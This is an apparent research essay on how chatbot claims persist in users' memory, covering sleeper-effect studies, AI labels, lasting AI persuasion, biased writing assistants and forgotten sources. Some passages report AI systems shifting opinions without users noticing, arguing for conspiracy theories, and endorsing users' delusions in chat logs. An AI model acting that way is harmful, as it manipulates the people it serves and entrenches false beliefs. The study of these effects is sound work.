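The closest test with people used social media posts. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT paraphrase false messages from two American disinformation campaigns, one about a stolen election and one about the Covid-19 pandemic. They then showed 1,200 people either the paraphrases, near-identical copies of the original messages, or unrelated control posts.

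People who read the paraphrases did not believe the claims significantly more than the control group did. For the exact claim they had seen, the difference was 0.13 points on a six-point scale (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.29). But they did think more people agreed with the campaign's broader story. The copies had no significant effect on either measure, although the direct comparisons between paraphrases and copies were not significant either.

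This is weak evidence against an illusory truth effect for AI text. Most participants already doubted the claims, rating the exact ones at about 2.5 out of 6, and the effect tends to be strongest when people are unsure. Many people are unsure about drug interactions, so repetition might influence their beliefs about those more. The posts also looked like messages from many people, while someone who talks to a chatbot knows it wrote all the answers.

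The finding about agreement could still matter for chatbots if users forget where claims came from. A user who remembers three differently worded warnings but forgets that they all came from the same chatbot might think that several sources agree. To test this, researchers could have a chatbot mention some unfamiliar claims once and others in several sessions, with the same evidence for each. A week later, participants would rate the claims alongside new ones, say where they had encountered each claim, and estimate how many separate sources had supported it.

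## Why discounted claims can gain influence later

Many chatbot users have a reason to doubt what they read because they know chatbots make mistakes. Someone who dismisses an argument because a chatbot wrote it is responding to a discounting cue, information that gives a reason to reject a message. Weeks later, they may remember the argument without thinking of why they rejected it, and find it convincing. Psychologists have looked for this sleeper effect since the 1940s, mostly with articles and advertisements, but have often failed to find it.

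### Army films and distrusted sources

During the Second World War, the US Army showed soldiers the film series *Why We Fight*. The psychologist Carl Hovland and two colleagues measured soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after a film. According to PsyBlog's *Sleeper Effect In Psychology* (2021), soldiers who watched a film about the Battle of Britain showed little extra sympathy for the British after five days but more after nine weeks. This was surprising because persuasion usually fades.

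In 1949 Hovland's team offered four explanations for delayed influence. One was that people forget the source of information faster than the information itself, so a film that soldiers had at first dismissed as propaganda could later gain influence. The study could not test this idea because it compared soldiers who saw the film with soldiers who did not, without varying the film's source.

In an experiment published in 1951, Hovland and Weiss had people read articles on topics such as atomic submarines and the future of cinemas, and attributed each article to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. At first, the articles from trustworthy sources persuaded people more. Over time, these articles lost influence, while those from untrustworthy sources kept theirs or gained a little. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, calculate that agreement with the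 articles from untrustworthy sources rose by 0.13 to 0.32 standard deviations on the four topics. None of these increases was statistically significant on its own.

Most participants could still name the source, so Hovland and Weiss replaced the idea of forgetting with dissociation, proposing that people still know the source but no longer think of it when they consider the topic. In 1953 Kelman and Hovland reminded some people of a distrusted source just before a delayed test. Agreement fell slightly among them and rose slightly among those not reminded, as dissociation predicts, but again neither change was statistically significant.

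### A real rise or a narrower gap

The gap in persuasiveness between a trusted article and a distrusted one can close over time for two reasons. People who rejected the distrusted article may come to agree with it more than they did at first, which psychologists call an absolute sleeper effect. Or the trusted article may lose more of its influence than the distrusted one, which they call a relative sleeper effect. Only an absolute effect means that a rejected claim has become more persuasive.

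An invented example shows the difference. Suppose an article by itself raises agreement with its conclusion by 20 points on a 100-point scale, and half of that effect is gone six weeks later. A discounting cue lowers agreement, and its effect fades too. The table adds the two effects to compare readers with people who never saw the article.

| Cue | Cue's influence at first | Cue's influence after six weeks | Agreement at first | Agreement after six weeks |
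|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | +20 | +10 |
| Strong, fades quickly | −20 | −2 | 0 | +8 |
| Weak, fades quickly | −10 | −1 | +10 | +9 |
| Strong, fades slowly | −20 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

With any of these cues, readers' agreement ends up closer to that of readers who saw no cue. But agreement rises only when the cue is strong and fades quickly. When the cue is weak, agreement falls by a point, because the article loses 10 points of influence and the fading of the cue restores only 9.

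Researchers also have to rule out two other explanations for a later change in opinion. A cue might first turn readers against the article's conclusion, so that a return to their original opinion looks like persuasion. Opinions may also drift for unrelated reasons, so an experiment needs a group that never reads the article.

Many early findings did not meet this standard. Thomas Cook reviewed 13 experiments in 1971 and found little evidence of an absolute effect. Capon and Hulbert concluded in a 1973 review that researchers would do better to accept that there was no effect than to keep studying it. Gillig and Greenwald (1974) ran seven tests with 656 people and found only a relative effect.

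In 1978 Charles Gruder and colleagues replied that most experiments had not tested the effect fairly. They argued that the message must be persuasive, that the cue must completely suppress its influence at first, and that people must stop associating the two before the message loses its force. In their own experiments, the message's influence rose over time only when these conditions were met.

### Seventeen experiments

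*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports experiments designed to find a procedure that would reliably produce the sleeper effect. In the first 16, students read many short messages on a computer and gave their opinions either immediately or several screens later. Some of the messages praised invented products and were attributed to either the manufacturer or *Consumer Reports*.

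In the first four experiments, the source appeared above the message, and the results showed only a relative effect. The researchers then named the source after the message. Agreement rose over time in the seventh experiment, but a nearly exact repeat did not show the same rise. Across all 16 experiments, five of the 26 tests of the effect showed a significant rise, and in four of those five the discounting cue came after the message. Even with the cue last, the average effect size was only 0.065, on a measure where 0.2 counts as small.

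The seventeenth experiment repeated one by Gruder and colleagues, with longer material and a longer delay. Students read an article against the four-day work week, going through each paragraph twice and underlining its main point. In a note, the magazine's editor said that new research had shown the article's conclusion to be false. Some students read this note before the article and others after it. Six weeks later, an interviewer telephoned them for what seemed to be an unrelated survey and reached 294 of the 400 students.

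At first, students who had read the note after the article agreed with the article about as much as students who had never seen the article. After six weeks, they agreed significantly more. Students who had read the note before the article showed no such rise. When the interviewer asked where they had recently come across the topic, half of those who had read the article mentioned the experiment, but only 8.4% could say what was in the note.

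This was an absolute sleeper effect over a realistic delay, but it was shown with only one article. Gruder and colleagues had failed to produce the effect with a different message, about a law that let drivers turn right at a red light.

### Why the cue loses its influence

If the link between the article and the editor's note simply weakens with time, it should not matter which came first. Pratkanis and colleagues therefore proposed another explanation, differential decay, in which the article and the note act like two opposing messages that readers do not combine into a single judgement. What people read first tends to influence them for longer, so a note read after the article loses its influence sooner than the article does. Readers who see the note first may argue with the article as they read, which makes the article less persuasive and ties it more closely to the reason for doubting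 it.

According to dissociation, people are persuaded because the source does not come to mind, so a reminder should bring back their doubts. According to differential decay, someone may remember both the message and the reason to reject it, but the reason no longer affects their opinion. A chatbot user could then say, "A chatbot told me that, and I didn't believe it at the time," yet believe the claim now.

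The explanations are difficult to tell apart. Across 11 data sets, Kumkale and Albarracín found that agreement rose more when fewer people remembered the cue. This suggests that memory matters, but both explanations allow for people forgetting the cue. Pratkanis and colleagues also accept that dissociation could explain why order matters, if cues that come after the message separate from it more easily.

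### When agreement rises

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. The next table shows how much agreement changed, on average, from the first test to the delayed one, in standard deviations.

| Group | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Message with a reason to accept it, such as a trusted source | −0.21 |
| Message without a cue | −0.11 |
| Message with a discounting cue | +0.08 |
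| No message | +0.08 |

People who received a discounting cue came to agree slightly more, but so did people who had read nothing. The average result was therefore a relative sleeper effect. Most of the experiments were small, with a median of 27 people receiving the discounting cue, so a single experiment could easily miss a modest rise in agreement.

Results varied widely around this average. When the topic mattered to readers, agreement rose by 0.26 if the cue came after the message but fell by 0.06 if the cue came first. Agreement also rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the cue came last and people had read the message more than once or already knew a lot about the topic. These features often occurred in the same experiments, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

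The kind of cue also mattered. Agreement rose by 0.22 when the cue was a disclaimer, such as a note that the message was false, but by only 0.02 when it was an untrustworthy source. The difference is partly due to order, since the disclaimers always came last. When the untrustworthy source also came last, agreement rose by 0.09 (confidence interval −0.03 to 0.21).

Together with the requirements set out by Gruder and colleagues, these results suggest that a real rise is most likely under the following conditions:

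- The message would persuade people if they read it without the cue.
- The cue cancels most or all of this persuasion at first.
- The cue loses its influence while the message still has some left.
- The cue comes after the message.
- People are able and motivated to think about the message.

### Weak arguments from a credible source

The classic sleeper effect involves a good argument from a bad source. Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017), in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, tested the reverse. People who initially discount a message because its arguments are weak might become more persuaded as they forget the arguments but remember the credible source.

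In the first experiment, 215 students read two advertisements for an invented party in a student election. One gave the party's arguments and the other described its candidates. When the arguments were strong, such as a promise to seek higher pay for students on work-study programmes, the candidates were unimpressive. When the arguments were weak, such as a plan to install cameras so that students could check the queue at the registrar's office, the candidates were experienced students of law and politics.

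After giving their opinion of voting for the party, the students answered questions about either the arguments or the candidates, to focus their attention on one or the other. They gave their opinion again about 45 minutes later. The table shows the average change on a scale from −5 to +5.

| Advertisements | Focus on arguments | Focus on candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, unimpressive candidates | +0.55 | −0.53 |
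| Weak arguments, impressive candidates | −0.26 | +0.40 |

Students' opinions improved when they had focused on whichever advertisement favoured the party. In a second experiment, 74 students focused on either the arguments or the candidates, and remembered more about the one they had focused on. This difference partly explained the change in opinion. A third experiment, on another topic, found the same kinds of delayed rise over two weeks.

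The rise for weak arguments was small. In the first experiment, the average opinion went from −0.37 to 0.03, or from slightly unfavourable to neutral. In the second, it went from 0.93 to 1.43.

Albarracín told the University of Illinois that the classic effect had occurred when people focused on the arguments and "the source was an afterthought." Chatbot users may focus on the source instead if they think of the chatbot as an expert. Someone might notice that a chatbot's case for a new diet is weak, forget the details, and later remember only that the chatbot recommended the diet. In that case the chatbot would gain influence because the user remembered the source. But nobody seems to have tested this with AI.

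### Advertising labels and news warnings

Everyday labels and warnings resemble discounting cues, and two studies have examined what happens when people forget them. In *Source memory for advertisements*, Raoul Bell and colleagues showed 122 students claims about products from invented brands. A label on each claim read "Advertisement" or named an independent foundation for product testing. The students rated how credible each claim was, spent about ten minutes on a digit memory task, then rated the claims again without labels.

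By then the students had forgotten most of the labels. Even when they recognised a claim, the estimated probability of remembering its source was between .02 and .37, depending on the source and how plausible the claim was. The next table shows their average ratings of the plausible claims, on a scale from −3 to +3.

| Label | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | 0.66 | 0.64 |
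| Testing foundation | 1.37 | 0.91 |

The credibility gap between the sources shrank from 0.71 to 0.27, but only because the foundation's claims lost credibility. This is a relative sleeper effect. In an absolute one, the advertising claims would have become more credible. The labels appeared a second before the claims, and that order rarely produces an absolute effect.

A second experiment, with 111 students, included unlabelled claims. The students found these about as credible as claims labelled as advertisements. They seem to have been sceptical of product claims in general, so forgetting the label "Advertisement" gave them no reason to believe a claim more.

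Warnings about false news have a stronger effect at first than later. In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) showed Americans 12 true headlines and three invented ones. Participants saw a warning that an invented headline was false either before the headline, underneath it, or only after rating its accuracy. Two weeks later, 418 of them rated the invented headlines again, without warnings.

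Warnings shown before the headline worked well in the first session. They lowered the average rating of a false story that suited participants' politics by 1.28 points on a five-point scale, compared with ratings from people who had not yet seen a warning. Two weeks later, people who had seen the warning first no longer differed significantly from people who had seen it last. At the end of the study, participants judged an average of 1.36 of the three invented stories to be true.

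Belief in the false headlines therefore rose again after an effective warning, as the sleeper effect predicts. Repetition might also have made the headlines seem truer, but most of the true headlines were repeated too, and their ratings did not rise. Some people may have forgotten where they had seen the stories. A fifth of participants said they had seen at least one invented story outside the study, and their belief rose more than that of other participants. However, every participant had received a warning by the end of the first session, so the study cannot show whether the warnings still helped two weeks later.

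The result also conflicts with the older finding that agreement rises only when the cue comes last, as do five experiments described by Petrova (2025) in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*. A team led by Xiaoyu Zhou found that people in China at first believed health headlines less if they began with a word such as "Shocking!" Their belief had risen after two weeks or, in one experiment, 54 days. It rose even among people the researchers reminded of the original wording, which is easier to explain if the word had lost its influence than if people had forgotten it.

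These newer studies suggest that a cue does not always have to come last. Order may matter less for headlines, which contain few arguments for a forewarned reader to dispute.

### Does an AI label make people discount a message?

A claim can recover from a discount only if people discounted it to begin with. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people discount a message when told that an AI wrote it. They asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, then showed them a message in favour of it. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

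The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96). Support was about one point lower with the AI label than with the human label, but this difference was not statistically significant. Most participants had noticed the AI label, since 94.6% of those who received it believed that an AI was the author.

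These figures limit how large a sleeper effect could be. At the edge of the confidence interval, the AI label reduced persuasion by about 1.7 points compared with no label. If people later forgot the label entirely, the message could regain only those 1.7 points. Losing just a fifth of the message's own influence in the meantime would cancel out this gain, as with the weak cue in the invented example.

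Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions only once after the message, so they did not directly test for a delayed rise. They also chose topics on which few people had strong views, and called the AI an expert, which may have made it seem more credible. People might have discounted the message more if the label had mentioned errors. Older participants responded about three points less favorably to the AI label than to the human one, but even a discount of that size would leave most of the persuasive effect.

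People may be more suspicious of AI in other situations. *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023) cites research in which people preferred human practitioners to chatbots for health advice, partly because they thought chatbots could not address their individual needs. The woman with the blood pressure tablets might therefore discount a chatbot's warning more than a student discounts its views on college sport.

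A label can also have different effects on true and false claims. The Debrief describes an experiment in which people found accurate information less credible when it was labeled as AI-generated, but often found misinformation more credible with the same label. If this is typical, forgetting the label would mostly restore the credibility of true claims, because people did not discount the false ones to begin with.

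No published experiment seems to have tested for a sleeper effect with an AI source over days or weeks. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for studies that follow persuasion over time. To detect an absolute sleeper effect, researchers would need to measure people's opinions right after they read the AI's message and again weeks later, and include a group that never saw it. They should also ask what people remember about the source, and vary whether people learn that the message came from an AI before or after reading it.

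### Users who might still show the effect

The older research would predict little or no later rise in a chatbot's influence on people who distrust AI, even though they are the obvious group in which to expect one. In an ordinary chat, they know the source before they start reading, so they may pay little attention to the answer or argue with it as they read, which leaves less influence to emerge later. The studies of headlines make this prediction less certain.

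The effect is more likely when people read a claim before learning that it came from an AI. An employee might find a colleague's report on a new supplier persuasive, then discover that a chatbot wrote it. If the employee distrusts chatbots enough to reject the report, its arguments could regain influence as this distrust fades. Even when people learned the source last, though, the average rise in influence was small for untrustworthy sources.

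Specific corrections fit the classic experiments better. Suppose the woman finds the chatbot's warning about her painkiller convincing, but a pharmacist then checks her prescription and says the warning does not apply to her tablets. The topic matters to her, she has thought about the answer, and the correction comes last, like the editor's note about the four-day week. A few weeks later, she might avoid the painkiller again because she remembers the chatbot's explanation better than the pharmacist's correction. This could happen even if she generally trusts chatbots, because the pharmacist's correction was her reason for rejecting the warning.

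A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is less likely to cause this delayed gain in influence, since it gives no reason to reject any particular answer. Users who read the notice and believe the answer anyway have not discounted it, so whether they still believe it a month later depends on how long ordinary persuasion lasts.

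## When a chatbot's claim becomes the user's own belief

A month after her chat, the woman with the blood pressure tablets might believe that the painkiller is bad for her and no longer think of this as something a chatbot wrote. It would be like the many other things she knows about her health without knowing how she learned them.

If this happens often, chatbots could change what people believe in a way that is hard to notice or check. The argument for expecting it runs as follows:

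1. Users store claims that a chatbot makes.
2. They forget that the claims came from a chatbot.
3. When a claim comes to mind later, they judge it by how familiar it feels and how well it fits what they already believe.
4. So they hold it as their own belief, without the caution that its source deserved.

The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that users would be cautious if they remembered the source. Someone who trusts a chatbot completely will believe its claims just as firmly whether or not they remember the source.

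No study seems to have followed the same claims through every step, so the evidence for each step comes from different experiments.

### Testing the steps

There is good evidence that these conversations have lasting effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for positions on British political issues. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained. But people can keep an opinion and forget the claims that led to it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) studied people who had discussed conspiracy theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump with a chatbot that argued against the theories. They were later less receptive to conspiracy theories about the second attempt. They may have become more sceptical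 in general without remembering any particular claim.

The evidence that users forget the source is weaker. Metzger and colleagues' participants hardly remembered which trivia came from AI websites, but they had not talked to a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants did talk to one, and nearly all of them said at the end of the survey that they had talked with an AI chatbot (98% of those who had seen no AI label and 99% of those who had seen one). Of the 497 participants who had read a notice about the chatbot's intent to persuade, a smaller share, 79%, recalled the notice.

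These participants answered in the same session, so the results are weak evidence of what they would remember after a month. Remembering a conversation is also easier than remembering which claims came up in it. The woman might remember the chat well and still believe she read about the painkiller in the leaflet.

Familiarity makes a claim seem truer when people judge it later, even if they can see its source, but users may also remember a chatbot's reasons. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo made people less confident in conspiracy theories they believed. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated why by changing one feature of the conversations at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people. The AI still lowered people's confidence when the researchers told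 them it would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, roughly halved the length of its replies, or replaced the dialogue with a single tailored message. Only instructing the AI to persuade without facts or arguments substantially reduced the effect.

This suggests that people change their minds because of the evidence a chatbot gives them, and do not just absorb its conclusions. A user who remembers that evidence can judge the claim by more than how familiar it feels, but she has usually taken the evidence on the chatbot's word too. If it tells her that the painkiller makes the body retain salt, she can see why that would matter for blood pressure, but she can't tell from the explanation whether the drug really does this.

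Users are poor at spotting false evidence in a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, fact-checked the claims that AI and human persuaders made. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Users therefore need to know something about the source to have good reason for caution.

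But users who know the source are often not very cautious. Telling people that an AI wrote a message barely reduces its influence. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, participants knew they were talking to an AI. Even among those with minimal trust in AI, Costello and colleagues estimated that belief fell by 6.7 to 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, depending on participants' other characteristics. Belief fell more among people with more trust in AI.

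The unstated assumption is therefore the weakest part of the argument. Many users seem to apply little caution when they first read a chatbot's claim, so they have little caution to lose when they forget its source. Forgetting could still harm them later, if they learn something new about the chatbot or ask it the same question again.

### Is this just persuasion?

Someone who still believes a chatbot's claim after several weeks may have found it convincing and may remember exactly where it came from, so a sceptic could argue that source memory plays no part in the lasting belief. Studies of how long AI persuasion lasts are the natural place to look for an answer.

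In the conspiracy experiments, participants described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated their confidence in an AI-written summary of the theory. They exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot, which took 8.4 minutes on average, and rated the summary again. In the first experiment, confidence fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group that talked to the chatbot about something else. The researchers followed up after ten days and two months and found no significant change in confidence since the conversation.

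*Science*, which published the study, later alerted readers to problems with it. Phelan reported in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the published data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses. The researchers still report that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect was present two months later.

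Political persuasion fades more. In the longest follow-up (Hackenburg et al., 2026), 2,782 people gave their opinions again five to ten months after talking to an AI or a human persuader. The table compares the three studies.

| Study | Subject | Delay | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | A conspiracy theory the person believed | 10 days and 2 months | No significant loss |
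| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British political issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% (12.9 points at first, 1.9 later) |

The studies differ in too many ways to show how much of the contrast is due to the delay. In the conspiracy conversations, for example, the chatbot answered each person's own reasons for a belief.

If users had doubted the chatbot at first and then forgotten why, its influence should have grown, as in the sleeper effect. In these studies it held steady or shrank, except in one small experiment, where it hardly grew. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) measured how far about 50 people moved towards a chatbot's moral views. The average shift rose from 0.087 straight after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later, but it also rose when people talked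 to a neutral chatbot, from −0.020 to 0.030. The gap between the two chatbots was therefore 0.107 at first and 0.128 later.

These findings fit ordinary persuasion, but they do not show that people remember the source of the arguments, because the follow-ups measured only beliefs and attitudes. In the 2026 study, the researchers never told people whether their partner was an AI and did not ask them, so some may never have known.

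Researchers could test whether people's beliefs still depend on the chatbot by discrediting it some weeks after the conversation. They could tell half of the participants that the chatbot had often invented facts, without saying which ones, then measure everyone's beliefs and ask where each one came from. If people remember the source and rely on it, the news should weaken their beliefs. If the news makes no difference, their answers about the source would help show whether they had forgotten the chatbot or had other reasons for what they believed.

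### Opinions from a biased writing assistant

Some of the closest evidence about ownership comes from people who wrote with an AI. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers set it up to favour social media for one group and criticise it for the other.

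Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Even so, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good for society.

In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had written with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant moved opinions in the other direction by a similar amount. Both shifts were modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

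Few participants seem to have noticed the assistant's bias or its influence on them. When the assistant disagreed with them, only 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, and about 20% thought it had influenced their argument. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded."

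At the end of the study, the researchers also asked participants what they had thought about social media before taking part. They had assigned people to groups at random, so these earlier opinions should have been about the same in every group. But the assistant had shifted the answers by 14% of a standard deviation. The researchers treat this mainly as a problem for their analysis, but some participants may have remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one than it was. Someone who does this will not notice that their opinion has changed, and so has no reason to ask what changed it.

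Sterling Williams-Ceci and Naaman later led two experiments with 2,582 people and found the same kind of shift. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, people wrote about topics such as the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and their attitudes moved towards the views in the assistant's suggestions. The preprint, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that the information in the suggestions did not fully explain their influence. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers attribute this to users writing the biased views themselves, which can change what they think.

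This is strong evidence that people can take on an AI's opinion without noticing its influence, but it is not evidence of source amnesia. Participants knew they had an AI assistant and answered the survey soon after using it, but they did not notice its bias or its effect on them. The argument's conclusion can therefore be true even if users remember the source, because a person can adopt an opinion as their own without forgetting where the suggestions came from.

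An AI can influence people's judgements without leaving them a specific claim to attribute to it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Working with it also made their own judgements more biased. The bias was a slight tendency to see faces as sad, and nobody could be expected to remember getting it from the AI.

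### Mistaking online knowledge for one's own

In 2015 the psychologist Matthew Fisher and two colleagues asked people to use a search engine to look up explanations, such as how a zipper works. Afterwards, these people rated their ability to explain unrelated subjects higher than people who had not searched rated theirs. This happened even when their searches found no answer, so they were not just reporting what they had learned.

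In 2021, Adrian Ward reported eight experiments with 1,917 people. People who had answered general knowledge questions with Google became more confident in their own memory and predicted that they would do better on a later quiz without the internet. Ward suggested that people lose track of where their own knowledge ends because search is so quick and takes so little effort. When he slowed the search down, the effect went away.

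Most of these results concern people's confidence in themselves. A person can overrate their general knowledge and still remember that they looked up a particular fact. Ward came closer to measuring source memory in an experiment that compared people using Google with people using Wikipedia. The Google users were more likely to mistake answers they had looked up for things they already knew.

Chatbots could have a stronger or weaker effect than search engines. A chatbot gives a finished answer to the exact question, so users do not have to compare websites or even see their names. But its reply may take several seconds to appear, and it reads like a message from somebody else. If delay and visible outside help remind people that an answer is not theirs, chatbots could cause less confusion than Google. In the nearest result with a chatbot, Zindulka and colleagues found that people often claimed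 an AI's ideas as their own when they had put those ideas into words themselves.

If users did mistake a chatbot's abilities for their own, they would be overconfident when they had to work without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, a month-long study by Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), found a large gap between assisted and unassisted performance. The 67 participants judged whether news items were real or fake and discussed them with a chatbot, then judged new items alone. The chatbot's help raised their accuracy by an average of 21%, but by the fourth week their unassisted accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. This suggests that they had not acquired the chatbot's skill, but the study gives no evidence that they believed they had.

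### Why forgetting a source can be reasonable

So far, losing a source has looked like a failure. Several philosophers have argued that it is normal and often rational.

In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman argued that people have limited memories and should not clutter them with things they are unlikely to need. If they had to remember the reasons for every belief, they would have little room for anything else. He therefore thought that people can reasonably keep a belief after forgetting why they adopted it, unless they have a positive reason to give it up.

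Alvin Goldman called this the problem of forgotten evidence. In a 1999 paper, he described Sally, who reads in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her. A year later she still believes it but has forgotten where she read it. Goldman thought her belief was still justified, and most people would probably agree. Otherwise, hardly anyone would be justified in believing George Washington was the first American president.

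Philosophers called preservationists explain such cases by comparing memory to storage. If a belief was justified when Sally formed it, memory preserves the justification along with the belief, even if she can no longer state it. On this view, the woman with the blood pressure tablets does nothing wrong if she checked the chatbot's answer carefully when she needed to, accepted it for good reasons and later forgot the episode.

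But memory cannot preserve a justification the belief never had. In Goldman's second version of the story, Sally gets the same fact about broccoli from the *National Enquirer*, an unreliable tabloid. A year later, everything looks the same to her as in the first version, but Goldman thought her belief was unjustified. Two chatbot users may likewise feel equally sure of a claim whose source they have forgotten. If one got it from a reliable answer and the other from an invented one, only the first user's belief is justified on Goldman's view.

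The objection is right that users don't need to remember the source of everything. It also draws attention to how carefully they judge a claim when they first learn it, since a user who is careless then won't become careful by remembering which chatbot made the claim. But early caution isn't enough, because some reasons for doubt only appear later.

### What a forgotten source costs

Suppose a chatbot warns a woman about a painkiller, and the company behind it later announces that the chatbot gave wrong answers about drug interactions for several weeks. If she remembers that the warning came from the chatbot, she can check it with a pharmacist, but if she has forgotten, the announcement will not seem to concern her. She could then protect herself only by doubting everything she believes about medicines, which would be worse.

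Harman discussed a similar case. A student called Karen takes an aptitude test and is told that she has a talent for science and music but not for history and philosophy. She believes this, but days later she hears that the results belonged to someone else. Harman argued that if she has forgotten which of her beliefs depended on the test, it is not irrational for her to keep them. Even if he was right, Karen may choose the wrong degree because she has forgotten where those beliefs came from.

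Forgetting where a claim came from matters less when somebody corrects the claim itself. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were uncertain about. Across four experiments with 3,996 Americans, the chatbots could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. People can benefit from hearing that a particular claim is false even if they have forgotten its source, but a warning that the source was unreliable helps only if they remember which claims came from it.

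Nobody can correct every false claim a chatbot makes in private conversations, so users will often have only general news about its reliability to judge those claims by.

### Counting the same answer twice

Forgetting a source can also make a user too confident. Suppose the woman thinks her painkiller is equally likely to be risky or safe. She asks a chatbot, which replies that it is risky. The chatbot is four times as likely to give this answer when the drug is risky as when it is safe.

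By probability theory, her confidence should rise to 80%. Her starting odds are 1 to 1, and multiplying them by four gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 4/5.

A month later she is still 80% sure, but she has forgotten the chat and thinks of the claim as her own background knowledge. To be safe, she asks the same chatbot again. It gives the same answer, which she takes as independent support. She multiplies her odds by four again and reaches 16 to 1, or 94%.

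| Times she counts the answer | Odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Once | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Twice | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Three times | 64 to 1 | 98% |

If the chatbot would have repeated its answer whether or not it was true, she has learned nothing new and her confidence should have stayed at 80%. The difference matters if she makes many decisions this way, because about 20 of every 100 such claims would be false, but she would expect only about 6 to be.

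In practice, a second answer may add a little evidence, because chatbots sometimes answer the same question differently. Suppose that, after giving this answer once, the chatbot repeats it 95% of the time if it is true and 80% of the time if it is false. The second answer then multiplies her odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so her confidence should rise from 80% to about 83%, far below 94%. Another company's chatbot would probably add more evidence, but less than a fully independent source, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

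The woman needs to remember the first chat to avoid the mistake, but remembering may not be enough. A claim repeated by one source might persuade her about as much as the same claim made by two sources, as in the eyewitness research.

The calculation shows how large the error could be, but not how often people make it. To measure that, researchers could have people ask a chatbot factual questions and rate their confidence in the answers. A few weeks later, the researchers would remind half of them where their earlier answers came from, then have everyone ask the chatbot the same questions again. If confidence rose more among those who weren't reminded, forgetting the source would be causing them to count the chatbot's answer twice.

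### Feedback between users and chatbots

A user can also tell a chatbot what she believes and have it repeat the claim back to her. If the woman writes that her painkiller and tablets do not mix, and the chatbot agrees, she may take this as confirmation when it is only repeating what she said. If she originally got the claim from a chatbot, she has now repeated it to a chatbot and received it back.

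In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of mutual influence in extreme cases. They analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Many of these people came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model classified 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

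The researchers then built a statistical model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely. This influence fades with each turn, but it can build up if new delusional messages arrive before it is gone. The table shows the estimates for the four possible directions of influence. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for a message's influence to halve, counting only messages from the party being influenced. I converted the averages in the last column from a logarithmic scale.

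| Direction | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average increase in odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.5 times |
| User to their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 1.5 times |
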